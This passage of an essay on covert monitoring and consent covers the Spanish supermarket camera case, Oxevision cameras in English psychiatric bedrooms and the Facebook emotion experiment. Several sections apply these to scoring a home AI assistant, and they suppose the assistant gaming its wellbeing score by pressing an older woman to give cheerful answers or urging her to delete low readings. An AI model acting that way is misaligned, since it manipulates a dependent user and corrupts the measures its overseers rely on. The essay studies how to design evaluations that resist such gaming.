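To decide whether the filming was proportionate, the court adapted six criteria from *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a 2017 judgment about an employer who monitored an employee's messages.

| Criterion | How it applied to the supermarket |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice beforehand? | Not of the hidden cameras. |
| How far did the monitoring reach, and how intrusive was it? | It covered only the checkout area and lasted ten days. Three people saw the recordings before staff learned of them. |
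| Did the employer have a legitimate reason? | Yes: heavy losses and a reasonable suspicion that several employees were stealing together. |
| Would a less intrusive method have worked? | The Spanish courts thought not, because a warning might have defeated the purpose. |
| What were the consequences, and did the employer use the results only for the stated aim? | People lost their jobs, but the employer used the recordings only to find and discipline those responsible. |
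| Were there safeguards? | Employees could complain to the data protection agency or sue for damages. These five had done neither. |

Failing one criterion does not decide the case. But if no notice was given, the other protections matter more, and only an "overriding requirement" to protect significant public or private interests can justify the omission. The court found that the scale of the suspected thefts met this requirement, but added that the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough.

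It also ranked places by how much privacy people can expect in them. The expectation is very high in toilets and cloakrooms, where a complete ban on cameras may be justified. It is still high in a closed office and clearly lower at a shop counter.

### The dissent and a later case

The three dissenting judges thought the majority had excused the supermarket from providing the one specific protection that Spanish law gave the employees. The law required a warning and allowed no exceptions. The judges thought visible cameras and a warning would have been enough to stop further theft. A warning would not have helped find out who had already stolen, but in their view the supermarket should have gone to the police for that instead of investigating on its own. They would have accepted secret filming only if an outside party had first verified the suspicion, so that an employer could not use the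 footage to justify having filmed.

Bregiannis and Chatzinikolaou agree that the court hardly examined the alternatives, which included visible cameras over the tills, security staff and talks with the union. They also object to treating ten days as a limit, because the supermarket had set no end date and would have continued until it found the thieves.

The majority's argument about notice seems right, because thieves who knew about the cameras would have stopped or moved. But the outside check that the dissenters proposed would also have kept the filming secret. The agencies that approved filming in the British hospitals provided such a check, and the supermarket had none.

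The court has since applied the criteria to other kinds of monitoring. In *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022), it voted four to three that there was no violation when a company dismissed a sales representative based on data from a GPS device in his company car. He knew about the device, so the judgment does not extend the permission for hidden monitoring.

### A wellbeing channel with no suspicion behind it

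The court wrote its criteria for employers, so they would not directly govern a company that scores a home assistant, but they are still a useful test. Suppose the company tells the older woman about the questionnaire and her daughter's reports, but keeps the mattress sensor secret from her and reads it every night for as long as the assistant stays.

The company would fail the notice requirement and would need an overriding reason to excuse that. Telling her about the other two channels would make matters worse, since she could reasonably assume that the list was complete. The sensor shows less than a video camera would, but it works in her bedroom, where she expects far more privacy than a cashier at a till. The supermarket stopped filming once it had identified the thieves, but the company's monitoring has no natural end because a monthly score needs new data every month.

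A legitimate reason would be the hardest criterion to meet. The hospitals suspected a parent of harming a child, and the supermarket suspected its staff of stealing. The woman has harmed nobody, and although she may hide her loneliness or stay in bed to please her daughter, that isn't misconduct. A more accurate product score is a weak reason to deceive her about the measurement.

The company would also struggle to show that nothing less intrusive would work. A warning would have alerted the thieves, but the company could tell the woman about the sensor and keep it secret only from the assistant. If she could not avoid mentioning it at home, the company could, with her agreement, use interviews on undisclosed dates instead.

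It could more easily meet the criterion on consequences by using the readings only to score the assistant and never to decide where she should live. Safeguards such as registering the sensor with an independent body are also possible, but a right to complain is of little use to her if she doesn't know about the sensor. The dismissed employees learned of the cameras when they lost their jobs, whereas she might never learn that she had been measured.

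The company would have a much better case for a hidden check if it suspected the assistant. Suppose the woman's questionnaire scores rise for three months while her daughter reports that her mother sounds afraid to give a low answer. The company could have an outside body confirm the grounds for suspicion, then ask the woman to agree to a two-week check that it hides from the assistant. The assistant would be watched without knowing it, like the parent in the cubicle, but the woman, unlike the children, could consent. The evaluator would also need a rule for when to intervene. If the check showed the assistant pressing her to give cheerful answers, the evaluator should intervene at once, even if another week of recording would strengthen the evidence.

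## Oxevision: cameras in psychiatric bedrooms and missing consent

Oxevision is a camera system used in bedrooms on English psychiatric wards. The camera is in plain sight in the corner of the room, unlike the deliberately hidden cameras in the British hospitals and the Spanish supermarket, but hospitals often failed to tell patients what it recorded or ask for their consent. Between 40% and 50% of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, use Oxevision. Much of the public evidence about it comes from the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating more than 2,000 deaths of people under the care of mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023.

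### How the system works

The unit in the bedroom contains a camera and infrared lamps, and the patient doesn't have to wear a sensor. Software estimates the patient's pulse and breathing rate from the video. Staff can request a reading on a tablet or on a monitor in the nurses' station, and they see up to 15 seconds of video with it. The software does not raise an alarm if a patient's pulse or breathing becomes dangerously slow, so staff have to request a reading to detect it.

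A second part of the system tracks movement and can alert staff when a patient gets out of bed, lingers by the door, leaves the room or spends more than three minutes in the bathroom, or when a second person comes in.

Zephan Trent, an executive director of Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT), told the Lampard Inquiry (2025) that staff should use Oxevision to assist their checks on patients, not to replace them. Some patients need at least four checks an hour. Checking exactly every 15 minutes would break the trust's policy, because the checks should not be predictable. Even without a camera, then, staff already keep the timing of ordinary checks secret from patients.

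### What patients knew about the camera

Hat Porter, of the campaign group Stop Oxevision, told the inquiry that EPUT's posters described the system vaguely and that the trust had not explicitly asked patients for consent. NSUN, a network of people with experience of mental distress, wants trusts to suspend the system. It reports that EPUT acknowledged staff had assumed patients gave "implicit consent" on admission (NSUN, 2025). The trust conceded that it should have done better.

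On 13 October 2025, Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at LIO (formerly Oxehealth), the company that makes Oxevision, gave evidence to the inquiry. The company said that the cameras were in effect recording continually. It accepted that this could possibly "constitute a very significant invasion of privacy", as the BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reports. NSUN describes this as the first time the company had acknowledged round-the-clock recording, but Oppenheim's *NHS trusts ‘must stop’ filming mental health patients in bedrooms 24/7* had reported in March 2022 that the system recorded non-stop and kept the video for 24 to 72 hours. Newspaper readers could know this while patients in the rooms did not, much as outsiders could read OpenAI's classifier prompts while users did not know that anyone had applied them.

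A patient who is told only that a device checks her pulse may reasonably assume that it films her only during the check. The supermarket cashiers made a similar assumption when their manager told them about the cameras at the doors. The patient also cannot tell when somebody is watching, because the infrared lamps glow all the time. Trent accepted that staff might have kept refreshing the 15-second view to watch a patient for longer, and he called this clearly inappropriate.

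The secrecy seems to have come from poor explanation, not from a plan to stop patients gaming the readings, since a hospital with such a plan probably wouldn't have put up posters. It was also unclear who was responsible for explaining the camera. Cozens told Channel 4 News that the company fully supports explicit consent but does not tell hospitals how to use its product, while EPUT told the inquiry that it had received too little national guidance. Oxevision is therefore useful evidence of what happens when people don't know how they are being measured, but it provides little evidence about whether deliberate secrecy would make the measurements more accurate.

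### Consent at five trusts

For its July 2026 hearings, the Lampard Inquiry asked other trusts how they had used the system. The table combines four of their answers, taken from the inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), with EPUT's practice. Several trusts use the cameras in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate patients who may hurt others.

| Trust | Where it has used the cameras | How it has handled consent |
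|---|---|---|
| Essex Partnership | Bedrooms, seclusion rooms and places of safety | Staff at first assumed consent. Under the 2026 policy, the camera stays off until the patient gives informed consent. |
| North East London | Bedrooms, until it withdrew the system from most wards; still in seclusion rooms and places of safety | The first procedure required staff to inform patients but not to get their consent. By October 2023 bedrooms were opt-in, but cameras in seclusion stayed on. |
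| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards | Opt-in from the start, but clinicians can overrule a patient who lacks capacity if they judge it to be in her best interests. |
| East London | Seclusion rooms only | Staff do not always ask, and a patient cannot opt out unless clinicians agree. |
| South London and Maudsley | One seclusion room and a unit for a single patient, until 2022 | Staff did not ask. Signs and meetings informed patients in seclusion, who could object. |

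The trust in North East London had an opt-in rule, but when it reviewed the system in July 2025, it found little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. The reviewers recommended removing the cameras from all bedrooms. A patient on a locked ward depends on the staff for leave and discharge, so she may agree to avoid seeming difficult.

East London defends its practice by saying that people in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed to discuss consent, and that asking could delay monitoring and upset them further. This is a good reason not to ask during a crisis, but a weaker one for having no standard process, since staff could ask many patients beforehand what they would want and explain afterwards what the camera had recorded.

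### Miss B's complaint and the national rules

In spring 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the health service, partly upheld a complaint by "Miss B", a former EPUT patient. *'Creepy' Bedroom Surveillance Tech a 'Clear Legal Risk' for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) reports that the trust did not seek her consent, give her adequate information, turn the camera off when she asked, or keep sufficient records of how it was using the system in her care. The ombudsman found that this use of Oxevision had "exacerbated her feelings of anxiety, vulnerability and fear", and told the trust to pay her £925.

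Under an earlier procedure that EPUT described in reply to a freedom of information request, the clinical team decided whether to switch a camera off. A patient's objection could therefore lead to a discussion while the filming continued. After the ombudsman's decision, the trust considered pausing the system but chose to continue with the opt-in policy, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). A 2025 review had already given only "limited assurance" about consent.

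Under the *Brief guide* (2025) that the Care Quality Commission (CQC) wrote for its inspectors, hospitals must not use these systems for covert surveillance and must make patients and staff aware of them. For people detained under the Mental Health Act, inspectors check whether the hospital follows the Act's code of practice and considers patients' views. For everyone else, they check whether it has considered consent or a best-interests assessment. A detained patient's refusal may therefore count for less than another patient's, even though detained patients cannot leave.

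NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to trusts in September 2023 urging them to make sure their use of such systems was lawful. It has since published principles for all digital technology on mental health wards. Under these principles, clinicians should consider whether a technology is appropriate, effective and the least restrictive way of caring for a patient. This makes it hard to justify switching on every camera by default, without considering the individual patient.

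The Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into the company in 2026, after campaigners questioned whether it was collecting, keeping and using patients' data lawfully. The Information Commission replaced the office on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026). Neither body appears to have announced a result. Kate Lampard, who chairs the inquiry, may make interim recommendations sooner. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that she would do so if she identified issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients.

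### The case for the cameras

The strongest practical argument for Oxevision is that it can avoid disturbing patients' sleep. Patients at risk need checks through the night, and a nurse who comes in to count a patient's breaths may wake them. With Oxevision, the nurse can take the count from outside the room. Trent said that trends in the readings had also helped staff identify sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. At Oxford Health, feedback from staff and patients was generally positive, although the trust's analysis was limited in scope.

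The company mainly argues that the system saves lives. It told Williamson that Oxevision had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm incidents on EPUT's wards alone. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* reports another company figure of 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to possible serious harm. These figures suggest that staff often acted on alerts, but they do not show how many of the incidents staff would have discovered anyway or how many alerts were false.

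Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at the University of Oxford, reviewed 45 papers for the Lampard Inquiry (2026) and found no randomised trial of Oxevision on mental health wards. They concluded that the evidence gives "only limited and cautious support" for using it.

The most widely quoted result is a 44% reduction in self-harm in bedrooms. It comes from a study of two wards with the system and some comparison wards without it. On the wards with cameras, self-harm fell by only 22%, and the fall was not statistically significant. The larger figure appears because self-harm rose on the comparison wards. If their rate changed by a factor of *x*, then

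0.78 / *x* = 0.56

which makes *x* about 1.39, an increase of 39%. Nobody has explained this increase. If the same thing would have happened on the camera wards, the system may deserve credit for preventing it. But the hospital did not choose the wards at random, and with so few wards one or two patients could change the rate a great deal. The study also counted only incidents in bedrooms, so it might record an improvement if patients harmed themselves somewhere else instead.

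Employees of the company took part in this study and several others. That is common in medical research and does not make the findings wrong, but a journal retracted a 2023 paper on Oxevision because its conflict-of-interest section did not mention that some of its authors worked for the company. They had named their employer elsewhere, where the anonymous reviewers could not see it. The lead author disagreed with the retraction. An expanded version of the paper, which pools results from six trusts, appeared in 2026.

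The wider literature has the same weaknesses. NSUN quotes a 2024 systematic review of surveillance technology on psychiatric wards, which rated the studies as generally low in methodological quality. Most had not involved people who had been patients, and 28.1% declared conflicts of interest. CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) reviewed 68 documents and found limited evidence that the technology reduces self-harm. Most of that evidence came from the study that reported the 44% figure.

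Cozens has argued that gaps in the evidence should not count as proof that Oxevision is ineffective or unsafe, according to UA.News' *Родини закликали заборонити камери у психіатричних палатах Англії*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. Her logic is right, but uncertain benefits are a much better reason to offer the camera to a patient who wants it than to impose it on one who has refused.

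### When the alarm works and nobody comes

The inquiry has heard that inquests into four deaths mentioned Oxevision, but this does not mean that the system contributed to them. To learn about measurement from these cases, we have to distinguish the system's failures to detect danger from staff failures to respond.

Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in April 2021 after staff found her unresponsive in her bedroom at a unit in Colchester. A member of staff should have been with her at all times. An inquest heard that staff had muted the Oxevision system and left her alone for 28 minutes. On that account, the main failure was in her care, and neither making the sensor more accurate nor hiding it from her would have made a difference.

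The way the system measures can still make staff less likely to respond to an alert. Suppose a ward has 15 patients, and each spends more than three minutes in the bathroom four times a day. Bathroom visits alone would set off 60 alerts a day, one every 24 minutes on average, and nearly all of them would be for harmless visits. Staff who silence the alarm because it is usually false will also miss a real emergency. Hospitals call this danger alarm fatigue, and counsel to the inquiry asked Trent about it.

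Staff may also rely on the screen. Peter Ment, a barrister for more than 70 families, told the inquiry that remote viewing had too often replaced direct observation. Staff can confirm from a reading that a patient is breathing and still not know that she is in despair. Priya Singh, a solicitor for some of the families, said in Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* that somebody has to go in and ask whether the patient is distressed and wants help.

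Sophie Alderman, who feared being spied on, was 27 when she killed herself in August 2022 while a patient at a hospital that monitored her with Oxevision. Her mother, Tammy Smith, believes that the camera added to her paranoia and that the alerts failed to protect her. Smith says there was no clear record that her daughter had understood or agreed to the camera. Nobody can know how Alderman would have felt without it, but discussing it with her could have revealed her fear before the hospital decided whether to use it.

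### Distress and avoidance

A camera in a patient's bedroom can change the condition it monitors. One patient, whom Channel 4 News calls Loretta, had worked in mental health care for more than a decade and had persuaded her employer to change how it used Oxevision. A year later, she became ill and was detained. She says the hospital used the system on her even though she had refused. To get away from it, she dragged her mattress into the bathroom and slept in the shower, which came on every couple of hours and soaked her.

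The camera could not measure her pulse or breathing in the shower, and staff could see less of her there than if they had switched it off and let her sleep in bed. If the hospital had been using the camera to measure sleep, it would have recorded a disturbed night but not that the camera had caused it. Some of the older people with monitors at home similarly unplugged the mattress sensor, although they, unlike her, had agreed to be monitored.

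Other patients describe being ignored. In the BBC's *'Filming me sleep on ward made my mental health worse'*, one calls the surveillance "dehumanising" and says nobody came into the room to engage with her. In Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, another patient, Ellie, says staff told her she had "no choice" when she protested, and made things worse by treating her with disdain and ignoring how much the camera distressed her. In November 2021 the Camden and Islington trust ended its trial on a women's unit after patients and staff complained that constant filming was harming survivors of sexual violence. The company offered to modify the system, but the trust thought some patients would still feel uncomfortable.

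We can't tell from these accounts how common such reactions are, because people who had a bad experience are more likely to contact a campaign or a journalist. Some patients find the cameras reassuring, though NSUN says this is often because they overestimate what the system can do. The Care Quality Commission's evidence review found that failing to obtain consent can cause patients significant distress. A trust that asks for consent first can learn whether the camera would reassure or frighten each patient.

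### Why patients hide suicidal thoughts

The best argument for a channel that patients don't know about is that patients often hide how they feel. In a survey of 547 people in therapy, the psychologists Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber found that 31% had lied to their therapist about thoughts of suicide. In a 2020 study, they asked 66 people who had concealed such thoughts why they had done so. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Shame and embarrassment were much less common reasons.

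Most of these people were not in hospital, but inpatients have related reasons to hide suicidal thoughts. Admitting to them may bring closer observation, loss of leave or a delayed discharge. In 2003 the American psychiatrist Katie Busch and colleagues studied the records of 76 patients who had killed themselves in hospital or soon after leaving. In their last recorded conversations, 78% had denied having suicidal thoughts. Some may have been telling the truth at the time, because such thoughts can come and go quickly, but a hospital cannot rely on asking alone.

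A sensor might detect something a patient will not tell staff. She may tell the nurse she is sleeping well when the camera has recorded her pacing at three in the morning. This would not prove that she was suicidal, since people pace for many reasons, but it would give the nurse a reason to sit down with her. If the patient knew about the camera, she might lie still and pretend to sleep.

### What discovery would cost

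The hospital would gain this information only while the secret lasted, and secrets are hard to keep on a psychiatric ward. Patients spend weeks together and compare what staff have told them. Many are readmitted, and some will have read about the system between stays.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with suicidal thoughts, 70 tell staff when asked. A hidden sensor reveals 10 of the other 30, so staff know about 80. Then the patients find out about the sensor. If only 50 are now willing to tell staff, and the sensor detects a fifth of the other 50 because the rest have learned to avoid it, staff will know about only 60, compared with 70 if there had been no sensor. If the sensor still detected a fifth of those who don't tell staff, staff would know about fewer than 70 even if the number willing to tell them fell only to 62.

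Nobody seems to have measured how much less honest patients on a ward become when they discover hidden monitoring. The effect probably depends on what the patient already fears. Jill Archibald, an expert in mental health nursing, advised the inquiry that cameras can intensify paranoia and that some patients had shouted at the device. If staff assure a frightened patient that nobody is secretly filming her, and she then discovers that somebody is, she has good reason to doubt what they tell her next. Her doctors will also find it harder to judge whether her other fears are part of her illness.

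Secret monitoring also doesn't remove a patient's reason for hiding the truth. Nearly half of the people in Blanchard and Farber's 2020 study said they would be more honest only if their therapist reduced the threat of hospitalisation. Some of them believed that even mild suicidal thoughts would put them in hospital. A therapist cannot promise never to hospitalise someone, but can explain which thoughts would lead to an admission.

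The woman with the home assistant has a similar fear, that she will lose her home if she answers honestly. The company can remove that fear more easily than a hospital can, because it wants her answers to score a product and doesn't need to decide where she lives. It could promise not to share her weekly answers with her daughter or her doctor, and tell her beforehand which emergencies would be exceptions. If she believed the promise, her answers might become more accurate without another sensor in her bedroom.

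## Agreeing to be told only part: the Facebook emotion study and authorized deception

Patients on wards with Oxevision could at least see the camera. In January 2012, Facebook secretly altered what hundreds of thousands of users read, while estimating their emotions from the words in their posts. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether people catch emotions from their friends' posts.

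### A week of altered news feeds

For one week, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software classed a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a positive or negative list. Some users' feeds left out positive posts and others left out negative ones. Each time someone opened the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

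Each of the two groups needed its own control group, because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones. A user who lost 10% of positive posts lost 4.68% of all posts, so a matching control user lost 4.68% of posts at random. The software then counted the emotional words in all these users' own posts.

When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The average person wrote about 200 words that week, so a fall of 0.1 points means roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

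Kramer and colleagues reply that small effects add up on such a large site. They estimate that even the smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. But the paper reports only averages, so it can't show whether a few people who were already depressed reacted much more strongly.

### Did the words measure mood?

The experiment detected changes in writing, and it is unclear how closely these followed mood. A word count treats both "not happy" and "happy birthday" as positive. Kramer and colleagues point out that such counts correlate with physiological and self-reported measures of wellbeing. But in 2019, when the psychologist Ethan Kross and colleagues compared people's Facebook posts with their reports of how they felt during the day, neither predicted the other.

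Kramer and colleagues also argue that people were not just copying their friends' words, because those who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. This could happen without any change in mood. Someone whose friends are posting bad news may tactfully wait to mention her promotion until the bad news disappears from her feed. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, perhaps because they felt low or found less to respond to.

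Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, studied the same question on Twitter without altering anyone's feed, since manipulation on Facebook's scale has unknown consequences for users. They observed a random sample of users for a week and used a statistical model to discount some other explanations. This method is less intrusive but gives weaker evidence about causes, since friends may be cheerful on the same evening only because their team won.

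### Consent by terms of use

Kramer and colleagues wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that every user gave informed consent by accepting the policy when opening an account. They added that software did the counting, so no researcher saw the text of the posts. That gives users some privacy, but a user who accepts general terms does not learn that the site will hide her friends' good news in a particular week, and she cannot decline to take part.

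No outside body had to approve the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked, decided that its review board had no role because Facebook had run the study for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish but worried that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. He noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the main US regulations on research with people. Kramer himself wrote that the benefits of the paper might not have justified the anxiety it had caused.

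### Asking permission to mislead

The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller have proposed *authorized deception*, in which researchers tell people before they agree to take part that the description of the study is misleading in some respect, but do not say which. The method suits research that full disclosure would undermine. For example, a person who believes that a cream contains a painkiller may feel less pain, and telling her that it is only moisturiser could remove the effect researchers want to measure.

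In *debriefing*, the researchers explain afterwards what they misdescribed and why, and they may offer to delete the person's data. This corrects her false beliefs and lets her object, but it comes too late for her to refuse to take part, so Wendler and Miller want the warning as well. Miller and Wendler also recommend telling her that an independent ethics committee has checked that the consent form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, so the researchers may mislead her about the cream but not about the danger of a burn.

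### Does the warning spoil the experiment?

Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested this on 40 volunteers, mostly students, at York University in Toronto. The researchers told the volunteers that the study compared a new painkilling cream with a moisturiser, but both creams were the same moisturiser. The experimenter put the creams on two patches of the forearm and applied painful heat to each. For eight trials, the experimenter secretly applied less heat to the "painkiller" patch so that the cream seemed to work. In the final trial, both patches received the same heat, set to match a pain rating of 6 out of 10 for that volunteer.

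Half of the volunteers were warned, in writing and aloud, that the investigators had "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". In the final trial, the warned volunteers rated the pain 1.05 points lower with the fake painkiller than with the moisturiser, compared with 1.40 points lower for the others. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but a difference of that size could hardly have been with only 20 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, ranges from the warning strengthening the placebo effect by 0.9 points to weakening it by 1.6. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a placebo effect can survive the warning, but the warning may still weaken it.

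Nobody refused to take part after reading the warning, and nobody in either group withdrew their data. Nine of the warned volunteers and seven of the others wondered whether the painkiller was real. Most of the warned volunteers said the warning had made them curious, and 30% said it had made them anxious.

Thirteen of the 20 warned volunteers clearly preferred having been warned, but only three of the 20 unwarned volunteers said they would have wanted a warning. People may tend to approve of whichever treatment they received. Martin and Katz also suspect that some unwarned volunteers hid their annoyance because the person asking had just deceived them. A company that wants to know whether its customers mind having information withheld from them would do better to have someone else ask.

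Direct replications are scarce. *Attitudes and Perceptions Toward Authorized Deception* (Goo, Frangos and colleagues, 2020) compared how healthy volunteers and people with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, felt about taking part in a study that uses authorized deception. This was a pilot study of attitudes, so it cannot show how much a warning weakens a placebo effect. But patients' views are still important, because healthy students had little at stake in a fake painkiller. Martin and Katz note that deception may trouble people more when they rely on the deceiver, and the older woman relies on her assistant every day.

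### The American rule on agreeing in advance

The Common Rule now includes a form of authorized deception. The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, according to the current regulations in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*. Section 46.104 exempts some brief, harmless studies of adults from most of the rule's requirements. Under this exemption, researchers may deceive participants about a study's nature or purposes only if the participants agree in advance to be "unaware of or misled" about them, as quoted in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*.

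According to advisory committee guidance published by the US health department (HHS, 2017), a study of restaurant tipping qualifies if diners know they will learn some details only at the end. A study in which a fake date rejects students on a dating app does not qualify, even with the same warning, because the rejection could humiliate them. Participants' agreement to be misled is therefore not enough if what the researchers hide is likely to hurt them.

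Monitoring by the home assistant's company would fail several of the committee's conditions. The person must be able to agree for herself, so the woman's daughter could not agree for her. Researchers may not collect data through a device such as a Fitbit, which suggests that a mattress sensor would not qualify either. The intervention must last no more than a few hours on a single day. The committee rejects an example in which nursing home residents hear music every night for two weeks, although it considers the music harmless.

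Failing these conditions would not make the monitoring illegal. An ethics board would have to review the plan if the Common Rule applied, but the rule would not require any review if the company had no federal funding and no federal agency regulated the research.

### Defending a secret in public

A company that needs nobody's approval can still ask whether it could defend its secrecy in public. In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. This test would forbid too much if it applied to every detail of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against the mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date, but that does not make it unjust.

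In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), the philosopher David Luban allows for such cases by applying the test to the policy of secrecy instead of to each secret. For instance, the police cannot say where every unmarked car is, but they can say that they use them, explain why, and answer objections. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this second-order publicity.

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret *shallow* if people know roughly what they have not learned, and *deep* if they do not know there is anything to learn. The notice in Texas nursing homes, for example, makes hidden cameras a shallow secret. Pozen is writing about governments, but some of his argument applies to a company. People who discover a deep secret are likely to feel more betrayed, because nothing prepared them for it. Until then, they cannot offer information that they do not know anyone needs. If the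 woman knows that the company sometimes checks her sleep, she can mention that her new tablets keep her awake.

The result of Luban's test depends on how generally the company words its policy. If it announced, "We read your mattress sensor without telling you," customers would look for the sensor, and it would no longer be secret. It could safely announce, "We use confidential checks to improve our products," and then hide the same sensor. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, finds a similar problem in American courts, which have relied on the general reason for police secrecy to decide individual claims. It recommends that courts instead consider the marginal risk of each disclosure. The company would likewise have to show how much naming the mattress sensor would increase gaming, given what the woman and the assistant already know.

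Luban also suggests that when publicity would defeat a policy, this is a sign of injustice only if the people who would defeat it have at least partly justifiable reasons. A woman who unplugs a sensor because she does not want a company to record her in bed has such a reason, unlike thieves who hide stolen goods after a warning. If she would unplug the sensor, that is a reason not to hide it from her. An assistant that games an announced measure has no such justification, so secrecy toward the assistant is much easier to defend.

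### A channel she cannot identify

Even if the company can defend its policy in public, the woman may be unable to decide for herself. Suppose she agrees that it may check on her in ways it will not describe. She has accepted a category of monitoring, but if she refused, it would probably be because of particular channels. She might not mind a stranger telephoning her, but mind very much if the stranger asked her neighbour whether she drinks. If she does not know that the company might ask her neighbour, she cannot weigh the embarrassment or refuse to allow the questioning.

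This is a serious objection to authorized deception. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) tells researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, and the identity of the channel might well affect the woman's willingness. The company cannot solve the problem by guessing what she would accept, because it has an interest in assuming she would agree.

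Pozen observes that nobody can give fully informed consent to a secret, since asking for it would reveal the secret. He argues that voters can still authorise officials to keep certain kinds of secret, provided someone reviews their decisions afterwards. The woman could have more control than a voter, who must accept the majority's decision. If the company shows her a list of every channel it might use, she can strike out any she dislikes, and the company can keep secret only which of the remaining channels it reads and when.

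This answers most of the objection, but channels she accepts one by one may reveal more in combination. Records of her sleep, her phone calls and her daughter's impressions might each seem harmless, yet together suggest that she is becoming forgetful. She should therefore also be able to limit which channels the company combines and what it may infer from them.

### A consent procedure for the home assistant

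The company might offer her six channels. The choices in this example are invented.

| Possible channel | What it could reveal | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Her own account of her mood and loneliness | Yes |
| Telephone interview | The same in more detail, told to a stranger | Yes |
| Mattress sensor | When she is in bed and how restless she is | No |
| Daughter's report | How she seems to her family | Yes, but nothing about money |
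| Neighbour's report | Who visits her, and whether she drinks | No |
| Nurse's visit | Pain, mobility and low mood | Yes |

An independent office with no stake in the assistant's score could then run the procedure:

1. Someone from the office goes through the list with her on paper, out of the assistant's hearing. She does not have to give reasons, and she gets the same service at the same price whatever she decides.
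2. The office keeps her answers, much as Minnesota's ombudsman holds copies of consent forms for hidden cameras. The company and the assistant know only the original list.
3. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the office takes a reading. If it does, it picks one of her approved channels at random and collects nothing from the others.
4. At the end of the month, the office tells her what it read and asks whether anything unusual explains the result. She can correct or delete a reading before it counts.
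5. The office gives the company an average over many customers, without names.

The company could publish this whole procedure and it would still work. Unlike the partial release of rules in the formal models, the procedure does not require anyone to keep believing something false.

Her two refusals leave four channels, the minimum for the secret draw to work at the costs assumed in the five-channel example. This gives the company a reason to press her to accept more, so the office, not the company, should go through the list with her. The score should also be used only as a held-out test.

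Her right to delete readings could bias the score. If four readings are 70, 65, 60 and 35 and she deletes the lowest, the average rises from 57.5 to 65. An assistant could raise the score by encouraging her to delete low readings. The office should report the number of deletions along with the score, and investigate if both rise. Deletions may be rare. None of the 40 volunteers in Toronto withdrew their data, nor did any of the 55 asthma patients in another placebo study that Martin and Katz cite, though neither group had reason to fear losing their homes.

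### Dementia, dependence and new channels

If the woman later develops dementia, she may forget that she agreed to the arrangement. The interviewer's calls would puzzle her, and the monthly explanation might frighten her or mean nothing to her. The office should ask her from time to time to describe the arrangement in her own words, and stop the secret readings when she no longer can. Her earlier agreement is evidence of what she wanted, but the secrecy helps the company evaluate a product, which it can do with other customers. Her daughter should not renew the agreement for her, because the daughter is one of the measurement channels and also benefits from the assistant.

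Her dependence on the assistant can undermine her consent even if she understands everything. It orders her food and reminds her to take her tablets, so she may sign whatever seems necessary to keep it. Similarly, some patients on locked wards may have accepted Oxevision to avoid seeming difficult. A promise that she can refuse without penalty will help only if she believes it.

The office could look for signs that customers do not feel free to refuse. If one customer in twenty would strike out at least one channel when free to do so, the chance that none of 100 customers does is

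0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%

If nobody ever refuses anything, the office should suspect the way it is asking. But some refusals would not prove that everyone felt free to refuse, because the most dependent customers might still accept everything.

Her agreement covers only the channels and uses on the list. If the office later wants software to estimate sadness from her voice during the telephone interviews, that would be a new channel, even though she has already agreed to the calls. The office should leave the software off until she approves it, and should not treat silence as approval. Otherwise the list would gradually become as broad as the terms Facebook relied on.

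### What the assistant could learn

The woman will probably mention the list to the assistant eventually. This does little damage, because the procedure assumes that the assistant already knows the six possibilities. But if she reveals which two she refused, the assistant can concentrate on the other four.

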